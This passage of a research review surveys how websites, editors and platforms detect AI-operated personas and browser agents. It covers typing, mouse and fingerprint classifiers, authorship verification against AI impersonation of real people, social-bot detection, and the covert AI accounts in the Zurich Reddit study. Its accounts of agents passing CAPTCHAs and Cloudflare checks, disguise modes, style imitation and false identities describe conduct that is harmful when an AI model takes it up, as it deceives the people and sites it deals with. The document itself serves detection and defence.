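| Claude for Chrome | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Typing "San Francisco" takes about two seconds at the students' pace and a fraction of a second at Skyvern's. The gaps between the students' keystrokes also varied far more, with a standard deviation of 79 milliseconds, compared with less than one millisecond for every agent in the table. The students often pressed the next key before releasing the last.

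ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted their text. Claude normally filled a whole field in one step, and typed only in the forum task, where the instructions barred every agent from pasting. Corrections were of limited use as a signal because the students used the delete key about as often as Manus and Skyvern did, though for different reasons. Skyvern repeatedly typed a phrase, deleted it and typed another with the same meaning, possibly because it was trying several versions of an answer.

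The agents scrolled in jumps. Skyvern and Manus often went straight to the target item, which suggests that they had found it in the page's code. Others moved down in short steps, as software would if it had to process a new screenshot after each one. The students scrolled more smoothly and usually for longer, although ChatGPT Agent scrolled further and for longer on average than they did. The clearest difference was in pointer movement. An agent's pointer appeared at the button just as it clicked, while a student's followed a continuous, curving path across the screen.

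These differences showed up quickly. Accuracy stopped improving after about three minutes of behaviour, or one minute when the classifier also had the browser features.

The near-perfect scores need some qualification. When the researchers trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, the F1 from behaviour alone fell to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for shopping and 0.63 for flights. Adding browser features brought all three back above 0.93. Because the scores are averages over eight classes, they don't show whether the classifier confused agents with each other or with people, and only the second kind of mistake matters for detecting AI-operated personas. The researchers also didn't test the classifier on any agent it hadn't seen in training.

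The number of people in the test also limits how precisely it can measure the false positive rate. A fifth of 546 sessions is about 109. Even if the classifier got all 109 right, the true false positive rate could be anywhere from 0 to 2.7% at the usual 95% confidence level. If 1% of a site's visits came from agents, a detector with a 2.7% false positive rate would be wrong in about 73% of its flags, even if it caught every agent.

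Undergraduates at one university are also an easy group to recognise as human. Whether the visitor pasted text contributed most to the combined classifier, but people paste text too, and password managers fill in fields without any keystrokes. People who use a phone, or who navigate by keyboard because of a disability, may never move a mouse. A site that treated missing mouse movement as proof of automation would wrongly flag some of them on every visit.

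Wang and colleagues also turned on Cloudflare's free bot controls and sent the seven agents back to the site. Cloudflare blocked only Manus, probably only because Manus identifies itself and appears in Cloudflare's directory of known bots. The other six finished their tasks. The comparison favors the researchers' classifier, because they trained it on these exact agents and Cloudflare's paid service does more than the free one. But many small sites have only the free controls.

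### What a single visit gives away

In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) studied how much a site could learn from a visitor's connection and browser, without using behaviour. They set up several "honeysites", websites built to record visiting software, with different defences. Between January 28 and February 24, 2026, they sent 12 tools to the sites: six AI agents and six older scrapers and automation programs. They collected 1,383 visits, including their own, and trained classifiers to identify the source of each. They left out the simplest scrapers, which don't run a real browser.

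| Signals used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| TLS | 45% |
| IP address | 60% |
| IP address and TLS | 81% |
| Browser fingerprint | 93% |
| All of them | 99% |

The results depended heavily on where the agent ran. Agents on their makers' servers were easy to recognise. ChatGPT Agent, for example, always reported 13 processor cores and a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels, which no other visitor had. Agents on the researchers' own machines shared an IP address with the human visitors and often had the same TLS fingerprint, so only the browser fingerprint could tell them apart. Several tools offered a "stealth" mode meant to hide the agent, but these modes often made it easier to detect by introducing inconsistencies that real browsers rarely have.

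The human visits in this study came from the researchers themselves, using Chrome and Firefox on two Linux machines. Some of the agents ran on the same machines, so the classifier couldn't separate those agents from people just by recognising the hardware. The study shows that these agents left recognisable traces. But two machines can't represent the variety of browsers that real visitors use, so the study gives almost no information about how often a person using an unusual browser would be mistaken for an agent.

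OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, both running Claude Sonnet 4.5, got past every defence on the honeysites, including Cloudflare's challenges and two kinds of CAPTCHA, a test meant to let people through and keep software out. An agent can pass a CAPTCHA even when other traces of the same visit would identify it, so passing one is poor evidence that a visitor is human.

### A trace of the software, not the reasoning

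Most bot detectors classify traffic as either human or bot. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four such detectors on human sessions and simulated bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled a Chrome browser. A simple neural network classified 39.1% of the agent sessions as human, compared with 34.5% for a more elaborate network called SAINT, 30.0% for a random forest (which combines many decision trees) and none for XGBoost.

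The researchers then added a third class, "agent", and trained new detectors on examples of all three, which closed the gap. The F1 score for agents was 1.000 in all 30 runs (three types of classifier, each tested on ten random splits of the data). Each run held out only about 154 agent sessions for testing, so the detectors could still miss around 2% of agents.

Adding examples of agents to the training data probably did more to close the original gap than adding a third label. Choudhary and colleagues call the gap structural, since a detector with two classes has no category for a third kind of visitor. That explanation is only partly convincing, because XGBoost caught every agent with two classes, though the researchers consider its success a coincidence that might not last. They also accept that a two-class detector would catch agents if its training data included agents labelled as bots.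 The third label is still useful when a site decides how to respond. An airline might want to block a program that copies its prices but let a delegated agent buy a ticket, and it can't do that if both are labelled "bot".

Two features were enough for the detector to catch every agent without mislabelling anyone else as an agent: how often the browser reported mouse movement, and how much the length of clicks varied. The researchers had also built four features to capture bursts of actions separated by pauses, a rhythm they expected because a language model needs time to read a page and plan. When they removed features one at a time, they found that the detector needed none of these four.

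Both features come from Playwright, the automation software Claude used to control the browser. A person using a physical mouse produces a steady stream of small movements and holds the button for a slightly different time at each click. Playwright sends commands to the browser instead, so most of that activity is missing. This trace of Playwright was still present in tests with disguised agents, even when the agents replayed recordings of real people's mouse movements.

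The detector therefore recognises a way of controlling a browser, so a better model will not necessarily make an AI-operated persona harder to detect if it works through the same software. A change in that software could suddenly remove the trace, even if the model stayed the same. The study covered one model and one automation program, and the researchers expect that agents which control a computer by other means would need different detection methods.

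A detector using the straightness of the pointer's path alone caught 100% of agents only because it labelled every visitor an agent.

The human data came from a public dataset of people solving CAPTCHAs with a mouse, without typing or scrolling, while the agents filled in forms, logged in to sites and read Wikipedia. A detector could therefore have scored well just by learning that visitors who type are agents. To check for this, Choudhary and colleagues removed every feature tied to the task, leaving nine measures of mouse activity and timing. The F1 score for agents stayed at 1.000.

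That check rules out only the crudest version of the problem. Someone solving a visual puzzle with a mouse moves it almost constantly, while someone reading an article may not touch it for a minute. The rate of mouse movement was among the nine remaining measures, so part of the difference could still come from comparing puzzle-solving with reading. *FP-Agent* largely avoids this problem because its students and agents did the same tasks, and the agents' pointers still jumped from place to place without a path. It is fairly safe to conclude that ordinary browser agents in early 2026 did not move the mouse as people do. The perfect score is a much less reliable guide to how well the detector would work on a real website.

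The bots were artificial too, because the researchers generated them from assumed statistical distributions instead of recording real ones. This doesn't affect the comparison between agents and people, but it makes the scores that cover all three classes harder to interpret.

### Recognising the model behind an agent

An agent's model leaves some trace of its own. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models through the same harness, the software that connects a model to a browser, so differences in behaviour had to come largely from the models. Each model attempted 1,050 tasks, either answering questions using Wikipedia or choosing products on Amazon. A script recorded its clicks, scrolls, keystrokes and page changes, and the researchers used a classifier to try to identify the model from 41 features of the record.

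The study's average F1 across all 14 models was between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the tasks, well above the roughly 0.07 expected from random guessing. Its headline figure of 96% is for one easily recognised model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of tasks. The lowest individual score was 0.45. Timing was the most useful signal, especially how long a model waited before acting and how much its pauses varied. Recognising a model took a fairly long record. The average F1 was 0.27 after 10 recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, close to the 0.75 for complete sessions.

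Choudhary and colleagues found similar rhythms unnecessary, but they were distinguishing agents from people, and the automation software makes that difference so clear that a detector needs little else. When every visitor is an agent using the same software, a detector can only tell them apart by how their models behave.

Those habits depended heavily on the harness. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a classifier on six models in one harness and tested it on the same models in another. The F1 fell to between 0.10 and 0.21, about what guessing would achieve. Training on both harnesses brought it back to between 0.74 and 0.81. Training on Wikipedia and testing on Amazon, or the reverse, also reduced the F1 for all 14 models to below 0.30. A website would therefore need examples of each model in each common harness, recorded on its own pages.

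Models missing from the training data were harder still. The classifier usually distinguished them from familiar models better than chance, but often only slightly, with an AUC not far above 0.60. It did worse than chance on three of the four sets of tasks for Seed-2.0-Lite, which it recognised easily once it had examples. Retraining on 14 models takes about three seconds, but collecting new examples takes much longer. For this study, collection took about three days and $2,890 in model fees.

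Across 14 models, the correlation between ability and recognisability was close to zero, although Claude Opus 4.6, which answered 88% of one set of questions correctly, was harder to recognise (F1 of 0.69) than UI-TARS, a small model that answered 3% correctly (F1 of 0.90). The overall result is mildly encouraging for detection, but 14 models from roughly the same period are weak evidence of how later ones will behave.

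Lugoloobi and colleagues included no human visitors because they assumed that visitors had already been identified as agents. Their method can't separate people from agents, and it is of limited use against false personas. If two accounts show the same combination of model and harness, one party might be running both, but thousands of unrelated customers could be using the same popular product.

### From a few minutes to a year

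None of these studies followed an account for months. Most agents in *FP-Agent* finished a task within three minutes, Lugoloobi and colleagues stopped each session after five minutes, and honeysite visitors usually just opened a page and submitted a short form. An AI-operated persona might log in several hundred times a year, from different devices and for many purposes. No one has measured how reliable these signals are under those conditions.

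Most of the agents also ran with their default settings, with no attempt to seem human. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) reports a stress test of more determined disguise, in which coordinated changes defeated all the checks tested, although the timing between actions remained a possible signal. A visitor who passes such checks may therefore be a person or a well-disguised agent. Failing them is more informative, if the site has allowed for phones, password managers and other innocent explanations.

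Agents also change quickly. Wang and colleagues saw ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint change during their study, and Fayolle and colleagues noticed changes in several tools within four months. A detector could therefore be out of date within months of being trained. Over a year, software updates alone might make an account run by an agent appear to change hands several times.

People seem to be steadier. Kang and colleagues cite a two-year study by Crichton and others, which found that the browsing behaviour of 150,000 people was distinctive and slow to change. A site could therefore compare an account with its own past. If a woman typed her own messages for three years and then handed the account to an agent, the account's typing rhythm would probably change abruptly. The comparison is much less useful for a persona that an agent has run from the first day, because there is no earlier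 human record. To expose an imitation of a particular person, the site would need a record of how the real person types, which it would have only if that person also used the site.

Keeping such records for years puts privacy at risk, since typing rhythm can identify people. Elmore and Wolters write that Cloudflare doesn't tie its behavioural signals to user accounts, login identities or lasting profiles. This protects visitors but prevents the system from detecting changes in an account's behaviour from one month to the next. If a site did keep the records, repeated sessions could add evidence, though less than their number suggests when each one contains the same trace.

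These detectors can't distinguish a delegated agent from an AI-operated persona that uses the same product, and neither can the classifier that Yan and colleagues trained on chats. Some agents, such as ChatGPT Agent, identify themselves by signing their requests.

The detectors would probably also have missed the seven fake journalists that OpenAI reported, because people ran those personas. The editors who received the pitches couldn't have checked these signals themselves, because only the website or service that someone is using can record them. An editor who receives a pitch by email has just the text.

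## Whether the writing matches the real person

If an emailed pitch carries a real journalist's name, the editor can compare it with articles the journalist is known to have written. Authorship verification does this systematically, by testing whether the author of a set of known texts also wrote a disputed one. Forensic linguists used it long before AI could imitate anyone. Jamie Starbuck, for example, murdered his wife Debbie and then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Linguists identified the imitation because his semicolons had a different grammatical function from hers (Zeng and Nini, 2026, *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*).

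Authorship verification, like a comparison of typing rhythms, needs a genuine record to compare with. It can therefore help when an AI-operated persona imitates a specific person or takes over someone's account, but it can't help in the same way with an invented persona, such as OpenAI's seven fake journalists.

### From known texts to a likelihood ratio

The analyst first collects texts known to be by the real person, preferably of the same kind as the disputed one, since a person may write differently in a report and in a text message. Software then converts each text into a list of numbers that describes its style. Some methods count short runs of characters or look at the order of function words. They may first replace nouns, verbs and adjectives with grammatical labels, so that two emails don't look alike merely because both discuss a merger. Other methods use a neural network trained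 on many writers' work to give similar numbers to texts by the same person.

The next step is to measure the distance between the texts. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, did this for 2,144 Amazon reviewers, using reviews of about 700 words and a network called LUAR. Two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.371 apart. The two sets of distances overlap because some people write inconsistently and some strangers write alike. A threshold of 0.265 separated them best, so a disputed review at a distance of 0.25 from the person's known reviews would count as that person's work.

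That verdict makes the difference between 0.25 and 0.28 look larger than it is and leaves out the larger difference between 0.28 and 0.35. A likelihood ratio is more informative. It measures how many times more probable the observed distance is if the known author wrote the text than if someone else did. Analysts calibrate it on pairs of texts whose authors they know, so that it reflects how often each distance actually occurs.

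The table gives rough ratios for the Amazon reviews, based on the assumption that both sets of distances follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.071. That value matches the separation that Gupta and Ishihara report.

| Distance | Verdict at a threshold of 0.265 | Approximate likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Same author | 18 to 1 for the same author |
| 0.25 | Same author | 3 to 1 for the same author |
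| 0.28 | Different author | About even |
| 0.35 | Different author | 10 to 1 for a different author |

The base rate matters too. If one in 100 emails in the journalist's name is fake, a likelihood ratio of 10 to 1 in favor of a different author raises the probability that this one is fake from 1% to about 9%. That is a good reason to telephone the journalist, but it's too weak to justify an accusation.

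### Why AI detection answers another question

General AI-text detectors estimate whether a machine wrote a text, not whether the named author did, so a human impostor such as Starbuck would pass. Conversely, an AI imitation can resemble the named author's work and still look machine-written. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) applied both authorship verification and AI detection to language models' imitations of 400 people. The verification software matched 96% of GPT-4o's imitation emails to the person being imitated, but GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, classed only 17% of them as human. For news articles, the figures were 95% and less than 0.1%.

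GPTZero's results also depended on which model wrote the text. It classified 54% of the emails by Gemini 2.0 Flash as human-written, possibly because GPTZero's makers had tuned it to recognise GPT models.

### How well prompted models imitate a style

Gupta and Ishihara gave six models three reviews by one person and asked for a new one about a different kind of product. They repeated this for 100 reviewers, with both a short prompt and a more detailed one. They counted an imitation as successful if its distance from the samples was below 0.265. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded.

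Gemini did best largely by copying. With each prompt, its reviews contained roughly 700 exact sentence matches with the samples, compared with 58 between two halves of the reviewers' own work. The detailed prompt included an instruction not to copy, but this made little difference. One reviewer had complained about buying a Proctor-Silex, and Gemini repeated the complaint almost word for word, but replaced the brand name with "the off-brand torture device". Checking for repeated sentences would expose this kind of imitation, as long as the detector's known texts include the ones the model copied.

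People reuse their favourite phrases even when they change the subject, but most of the other models did this less than the real reviewers did. Zeng and Nini similarly found that GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary than the people it was imitating.

Gemini would probably score below 32.5% when imitating ordinary people. Gupta and Ishihara chose the 100 reviewers with the most consistent styles, and found that consistent writers were easier to imitate. Having an unusual style gave no reliable protection. The threshold was also loose because it came from the whole pool of reviewers. Reviews by the same person in the chosen 100 were 0.131 apart on average, but an imitation would pass at 0.25 from that person's samples, nearly twice as far. A threshold fitted to each person would catch more imitations.

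Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o rewrite one person's emails, text messages or tweets in the style of another. They used four kinds of prompt, ranging from a one-sentence request to a procedure in which the model compared several plans and drafts. They then compared the results with the target author's genuine writing, using three statistical verification methods and three based on neural networks. In the vast majority of cases, the likelihood ratios favoured an author other than the target. One method, AdHominem, gave mostly inconclusive results. The elaborate prompts had no consistent advantage over the simple one.

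Some methods were better at rejecting the imitations than at rejecting genuine texts by other people. On emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher for imitations. Zeng and Nini suggest that LUAR and another network, STAR, may have been reacting partly to signs of machine writing. If so, that helps against an AI impostor but could count against a real person who writes with AI.

The tweets were the easiest to reject and the emails the hardest. Wang, Tripto and colleagues also found that informal writing was harder to imitate. They gave each model a summary of a real text and asked it to write a new version, with or without five samples of the author's writing. The table shows how often their verification software accepted the result as the author's own, with ranges across models.

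| Kind of writing | With five samples | With no samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Emails | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Reddit posts | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blogs | 17–21% | 8–10% |

News articles and business emails follow conventions that leave less room for individual habits, so generic text may be close enough to the real person's writing. Bloggers and forum users vary more, even in how they use symbols and exclamation marks, but the models tended to write in an average tone. Giving the models up to ten writing samples hardly helped.

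The high scores for news and email are mostly not evidence of good imitation. Even when the models were given no samples of the person's writing, the software accepted over 90% of the news articles they wrote. It compared each one with the article the summary was based on, so both had the same subject, which the software had probably learned to treat as a sign of the same author.

This may also explain why the two studies reached opposite results for GPT-4o on Enron emails. Wang, Tripto and colleagues' software accepted 96% of the imitations, while Zeng and Nini's methods generally rejected theirs. Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o rewrite a message by a different employee, so the topic didn't help the imitation pass, and their three statistical methods also masked topic words. Their result is better evidence of whether the model could copy a person's style.

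More determined attempts can do much better. Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 study by Alperin and colleagues in which strategic impersonation deceived verification systems up to 78% of the time. Ordinary calibration doesn't account for imitators. The 18 to 1 ratio in the earlier table assumes that if the known author didn't write the text, some unrelated person did. An imitator would produce short distances much more often, so the same match would be weaker evidence.

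### Models trained on a person's archive

Gupta and Ishihara, Zeng and Nini, and Wang, Tripto and colleagues all used general models with a few writing samples in the prompt. An impostor with years of someone's messages could instead fine-tune a model, which means training it further on those messages. None of the three studies tried this, so the frequent failures of prompted models don't show that verification would catch a fine-tuned one.

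Other research suggests that fine-tuning makes AI writing considerably more humanlike. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) concludes that training on an author's books reduced artificial features of style, such as clichés, rather than merely masking them. *When Detection Fails* (2025) reports that, for ordinary tweets, fine-tuning lowered people's accuracy at telling AI and human writing apart from 61% to 54%.

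*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) tested imitations on people who knew the person being imitated. After a three-minute text chat, each of 114 participants judged whether they had been talking to someone they knew or an AI. The best prompted model, a version of Claude, passed as the person in 25% of chats. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on the person's messages and equipped with a system that looked up relevant memories, passed in 44%.

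Acquaintances mistook the real person for an AI in 29% of chats. That is a very high false positive rate, even though the participants knew they might be talking to an AI and were looking for signs of one. Those who often texted the person were better judges. Close friends and siblings who rarely texted them struggled, presumably because they didn't know how the person typed.

*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used about ten years of one volunteer's private messages. Seven acquaintances and five strangers ranked the volunteer's real replies against replies from several AI systems. The acquaintances picked the real reply most often, while the strangers, who had only a basic profile, tended to prefer some of the AI replies. Fine-tuning helped mainly with the style of everyday chat, and looking up old messages helped with opinions and preferences. Systems that combined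 the two did best. The underlying model was small, so a stronger one might have convinced more acquaintances.

Like the strangers, an editor or a new match on a dating site may not know how the person normally writes, so it would make sense to ask someone who knows their writing.

### What friends noticed

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest test to a real impersonation. The lead author built an imitation of himself from about 434,000 messages in his chat history, a personality test and a short autobiography. The imitation ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old model, without fine-tuning. Twenty friends, who had known him for two to 13 years, each chatted with him and the AI at the same time, believing that another friend was doing the imitation.

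Seven of the 20 chose the AI as the real man. With so few rounds, the result is consistent with both guessing and friends being right about four times in five. The real man was answering two chats at once, which may have made him less like himself. When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, only six of the 20 said they had suspected it.

The imitation often overdid his style. It used too many emojis, repeated the greeting "Yo bruh" in the same format three times, and said "let's gooooo" near the start of a conversation, though he usually says it at the end. It didn't object when a friend called it incompetent, and the friend thought the real man would have. In another chat, he mentioned New Orleans, where he and the friend had been to a bachelor party. The AI saw the same exchange but didn't respond to the reference.

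Players might have exposed the AI more often if they could have asked about shared memories. The game limited them to set topics, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, partly to rule out questions like what someone had given a friend for his last birthday. Outside the game, a friend with real doubts could ask such a question.

Participants in the study by Shi and colleagues succeeded by asking about recent events, such as the Super Bowl halftime show, or about the person's surroundings. Asking "Are you AI?" didn't work. Questions about the news worked because the models in the study had no current information, but an agent with web access can look up the answer. Shared memories are a better test, but an archive of messages may contain many of them, so the safest question is about something the questioner and the real person did together and never wrote about.

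### Opinions and choices

An imitation could also be detected if it expresses opinions the real person doesn't hold. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the study). The model then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as if it were each person in turn.

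| Source of the answers | Share matching the person's own |
|---|---|
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model given only demographic details | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

People don't always give the same answers when asked again, so 79.5% is a more realistic target than 100%. An earlier version of the study reported 85% accuracy. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is a share of people's own consistency, not of all answers. On that scale, the best simulation in the table would score 92%, but giving everyone the most common answer would already score 75%.

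Asking about these opinions is a poor way to expose an imitation. Suppose a questioner knows what the real person answered two weeks ago. The best simulation would now give a different answer 27% of the time, and the person would do so 21% of the time, so a different answer favours the simulation by only 1.3 to 1. If each question gave independent evidence, the questioner would need about 230 of them, on average, to reach 20 to 1.

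Choices involving money were harder to predict. Participants played economic games for real stakes, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. The best-informed simulation was off by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and when people repeated the games, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The simulated people behaved too much like rational players trying to earn as much as possible, and the interviews didn't correct this. A persona may therefore be less convincing when making a costly choice than when stating a view.

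Other simulations have done worse. Wellyanto and colleagues cite 19 studies by Peng and others, whose simulations drew on more than 500 answers from each person. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation with the person's real responses was only 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. A simulation's accuracy evidently depends a lot on what researchers ask it to predict.

### When real people write with AI

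Someone who wrote her own emails for ten years may now ask an AI assistant to polish them. Wang, Tripto and colleagues warn that such tools tend to make writing generic and remove the personal touch. Her new emails could therefore differ greatly in style from her old ones, even though she decided what to say and sent them herself. A change of style used to be reasonable evidence of a change of author. It could now mean that an impostor has taken over her account, that she has given an agent permission to answer her email, or that she has started using a writing tool.

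The usual likelihood ratio compares a different author with the same author writing unaided, so it leaves out the possibility that the real person used an AI tool. In the earlier example, a distance of 0.35 favoured a different author by 10 to 1. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of genuine emails now go through an AI tool and that those emails look like someone else's work. The ratio then falls to about 2.7 to 1. It could not exceed about 3.3 to 1 however unfamiliar the writing looked, because 30% of genuine emails would look just as unfamiliar.

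Collecting more emails wouldn't solve this if the woman used the tool for all of them. The date her writing changed might help a little. An abrupt change on the day someone logged in from a new device and reset the password is more suspicious than one that began when her employer installed an AI assistant.

Analysts could compare the disputed emails with her recent writing instead, but those texts may contain the tool's style as well as hers. Gupta and Ishihara found that each model had its own recognisable style, so the writing of two people who use the same tool could start to look like one author's. Older texts avoid this problem but are weaker evidence of how she writes today.

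Detecting AI-written text doesn't help much here. The fake journalists OpenAI described used ChatGPT to polish their articles, but an honest reporter writing in a second language might do the same. An editor could learn more by asking about the reporting, such as how the journalist found a source, then checking the answer with that source.

A matching style is also becoming weaker evidence that the real person wrote a message. Wellyanto and colleagues report that in August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. An assistant with that access could draw on years of the user's conversations and answer a friend in a style close to the user's own. The friend might find nothing wrong, because the assistant learned the style from the user's messages and replies from the user's real account.

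## Account activity over months on social platforms

A message can look genuine on its own but odd beside the account's other posts. Social platforms keep records of what each account wrote, when, and whom it answered, often going back years. Detectors can use these records without a sample of any real person's writing, so they can expose invented personas as well as imitations of real people. Much of this activity is also public, so outside researchers can study it.

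### What a long record adds

Timing is the easiest part of an account's activity to measure, and it can reveal automation because people have to sleep and need time to type. *Autoreflection* (2026) reports that eudaemon_0, an openly declared agent, published 310 posts and 6,224 comments on Moltbook in eleven days, and that 48% of the gaps between its comments were shorter than five seconds. No person could keep up that pace, but an agent that comments twice a week would not show this pattern.

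Regular timing is a less reliable clue. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. The result is near 0 for an agent that posts every four hours, and above 1 for an account whose gaps vary widely. Over 14 days, 15.3% of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts scored below 0.5, which Li took as a sign of an agent following its own schedule. Another 54.8% scored above 1, which Li attributed to people prompting their agents. But irregular timing is poor evidence that a person is in charge. *Form Without Function* (2026) found it in 99 of 100 highly active Moltbook agents, many of which typically went less than a minute between actions.

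Replies show whether an account has relationships. On Moltbook, agents rarely commented on the posts of agents that had commented on theirs. Li puts this reciprocity at 23 times lower than in human social networks. But those agents mostly found conversations by browsing new posts, and an agent whose operator wanted it to keep up friendships might behave differently.

News events can show whether an account's interests shift as a person's would. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) used a language model to imitate 100 real Telegram channels, giving it their old posts and a feed of current messages. On June 13, 2025, the first day of the Iran–Israel war, the real channels' output about the region's conflicts rose to 10.6 times the previous week's median, while the simulated channels' output only roughly doubled. The simulated channels had already been posting too much about these conflicts,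 which accounted for 52% of their messages over three months, compared with 27% of the real channels' messages. These figures are totals for 100 channels, so the difference might not be noticeable in a single account.

A long record also lets a moderator check whether an account's biography is consistent. Someone who mentions working night shifts as a nurse in March and running a law practice in May is probably lying about at least one of the jobs. People also lie about themselves online, so a contradiction is better evidence of a false biography than of automation.

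### How a detector uses account history

A social-bot detector works like the classifiers for website visits, but its input features describe an account's history instead of a single visit. In *Account-history features for social bot detection*, Katyal (2026) used 24 such features, including account age, posts per day, the ratio of accounts followed to followers, and whether the owner had filled in the profile. On 2,432 Twitter accounts, a random forest using only these features reached an AUC of 0.977, compared with 0.830 for one that used the profile description and a sample post. In a held-out test, the history-based detector wrongly flagged 14 of 416 people and missed 37 of 314 bots.

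The accounts date from 2017–2018, and the human-run ones were unusually prominent. Twitter had verified 46% of these, at a time when users couldn't buy verification, and they had gained an average of 741 followers a day. The detector may partly have learned to separate well-known people from bots, so its false positive rate could be higher for someone with 30 followers.

A detector trained on accounts like these can fail on newer ones because it looks for patterns that older software produced. Katyal cites Ferrara's 2023 argument that the repetition and awkward grammar of early bots came from their operators' templates and crude rewriting tools, not from automation itself. A language model removes those signs, so the old detector gives the account a low bot score.

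Account history is harder to fake than text because the platform records the date an account opened. But an operator can let an account age or buy an old one, and Katyal accepts that sleeper accounts defeat detection features based on age. A change in behavior may still expose a purchased account, as in Katyal's example of an account with six years of quiet posts about a hobby followed by six weeks of coordinated political messages.

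### BotSim and later tests

In *BotSim*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024) tested 11 detectors on a simulated botnet. They collected a year of posts and comments by 1,907 real people in six Reddit news forums, then added 1,000 bots run by GPT-4o-mini. The bots spread disinformation about wars and US politics and also discussed other news. The researchers matched the bots' activity levels to those of real users.

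The table gives the accuracy of four of the detectors on BotSim and on two older sets of Twitter accounts.

| What the detector uses | 2015 accounts | 2020 accounts | BotSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile and activity counts (AdaBoost) | 95.9% | 85.7% | 77.5% |
| Text (Wei and Nguyen) | 96.2% | 71.3% | 50.8% |
| Text and counts (RoBERTa) | 95.1% | 85.1% | 67.6% |
| Links between accounts as well (BotRGCN) | 98.5% | 86.8% | 89.9% |

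The text detector scored lower than the 66% it would have got by labeling every BotSim account human. Each detector was retrained on each dataset, so outdated training can't explain the drop. The features themselves were less effective at separating these bots from people.

BotRGCN did well partly because of a flaw in the simulation. The human posts were recordings, so no person ever replied to a bot, and BotRGCN could learn this pattern because it uses links between accounts. When Qiao and colleagues reversed some of the links to imitate human replies, BotRGCN's performance at first declined.

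Later results look much better. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that combines profile data with scores from AI-text detectors and the order of an account's actions. The detector encodes the account's history as a string of letters, with one letter each for original posts, reposts and replies, and measures how far a compression program can shrink it, because a repetitive history shrinks more. It was 97.5% accurate on BotSim, while several older detectors scored close to 50%, no better than guessing in this test.

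That score is little evidence that long observation helps, because profile data alone scored higher, at 99.0%. Activity counts reached at most 77.5% in the original test, so the bots may have been identifiable from their usernames and descriptions, which a language model wrote. The order of actions alone was only 55% accurate on BotSim, but 88% accurate on a set that included accounts from a real botnet, whose operators had apparently put less effort into varying the accounts' behaviour. The labels may also contain an error, since TRACE-Bot describes the BotSim dataset as having about 1,000 people and 1,900 bots, the reverse of BotSim's own count.

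### Undisclosed agents on Reddit

The clearest field case comes from r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-operated accounts to join these debates without telling anyone. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the archive that the moderators later released, which contains 1,532 comments by 33 accounts in 1,515 threads. The paper's introduction gives the number of accounts as 34.

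For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, used a language model to pick one, and published it after a random delay. Some replies drew on the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which other models had inferred from the poster's history. Forum members award a "delta" to a person whose reply changes their mind, and the AI accounts reportedly received between 6 and 12 deltas each.

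The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on March 17, 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told members on April 26. It is unclear how many members had suspected an account before then, but some took the arguments seriously enough to award deltas.

The accounts' posting frequency would have done little to expose them, because they averaged one comment every two or three days. Their biographies offered more to check, because the agent claimed a demographic, professional or personal identity in 657 comments (43%), or about 20 per account. A moderator reading an account's whole history could have compared these claims, but a member who met the account in one thread would usually have seen only one. Jaidka and Ahmed coded each comment separately, so their counts don't show how often an account contradicted itself.

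Compared with people's counterarguments on the same forum, the AI comments were more adversarial and relied more on outside sources than on personal experience. This suggests the accounts had a recognisable style. But Jaidka and Ahmed already knew which comments were AI-generated, so their task was much easier than a moderator's.

Moderators and users objected to the covert automation, the false identities and the profiling of people who had not consented to take part. According to public disclosures, the researchers had told at least some agents to disregard ethical considerations. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The principal investigator received a formal warning. The same objections make the study hard to repeat. Qiao and colleagues cited ethical limits on deploying disguised bots as one reason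 for using a simulation.

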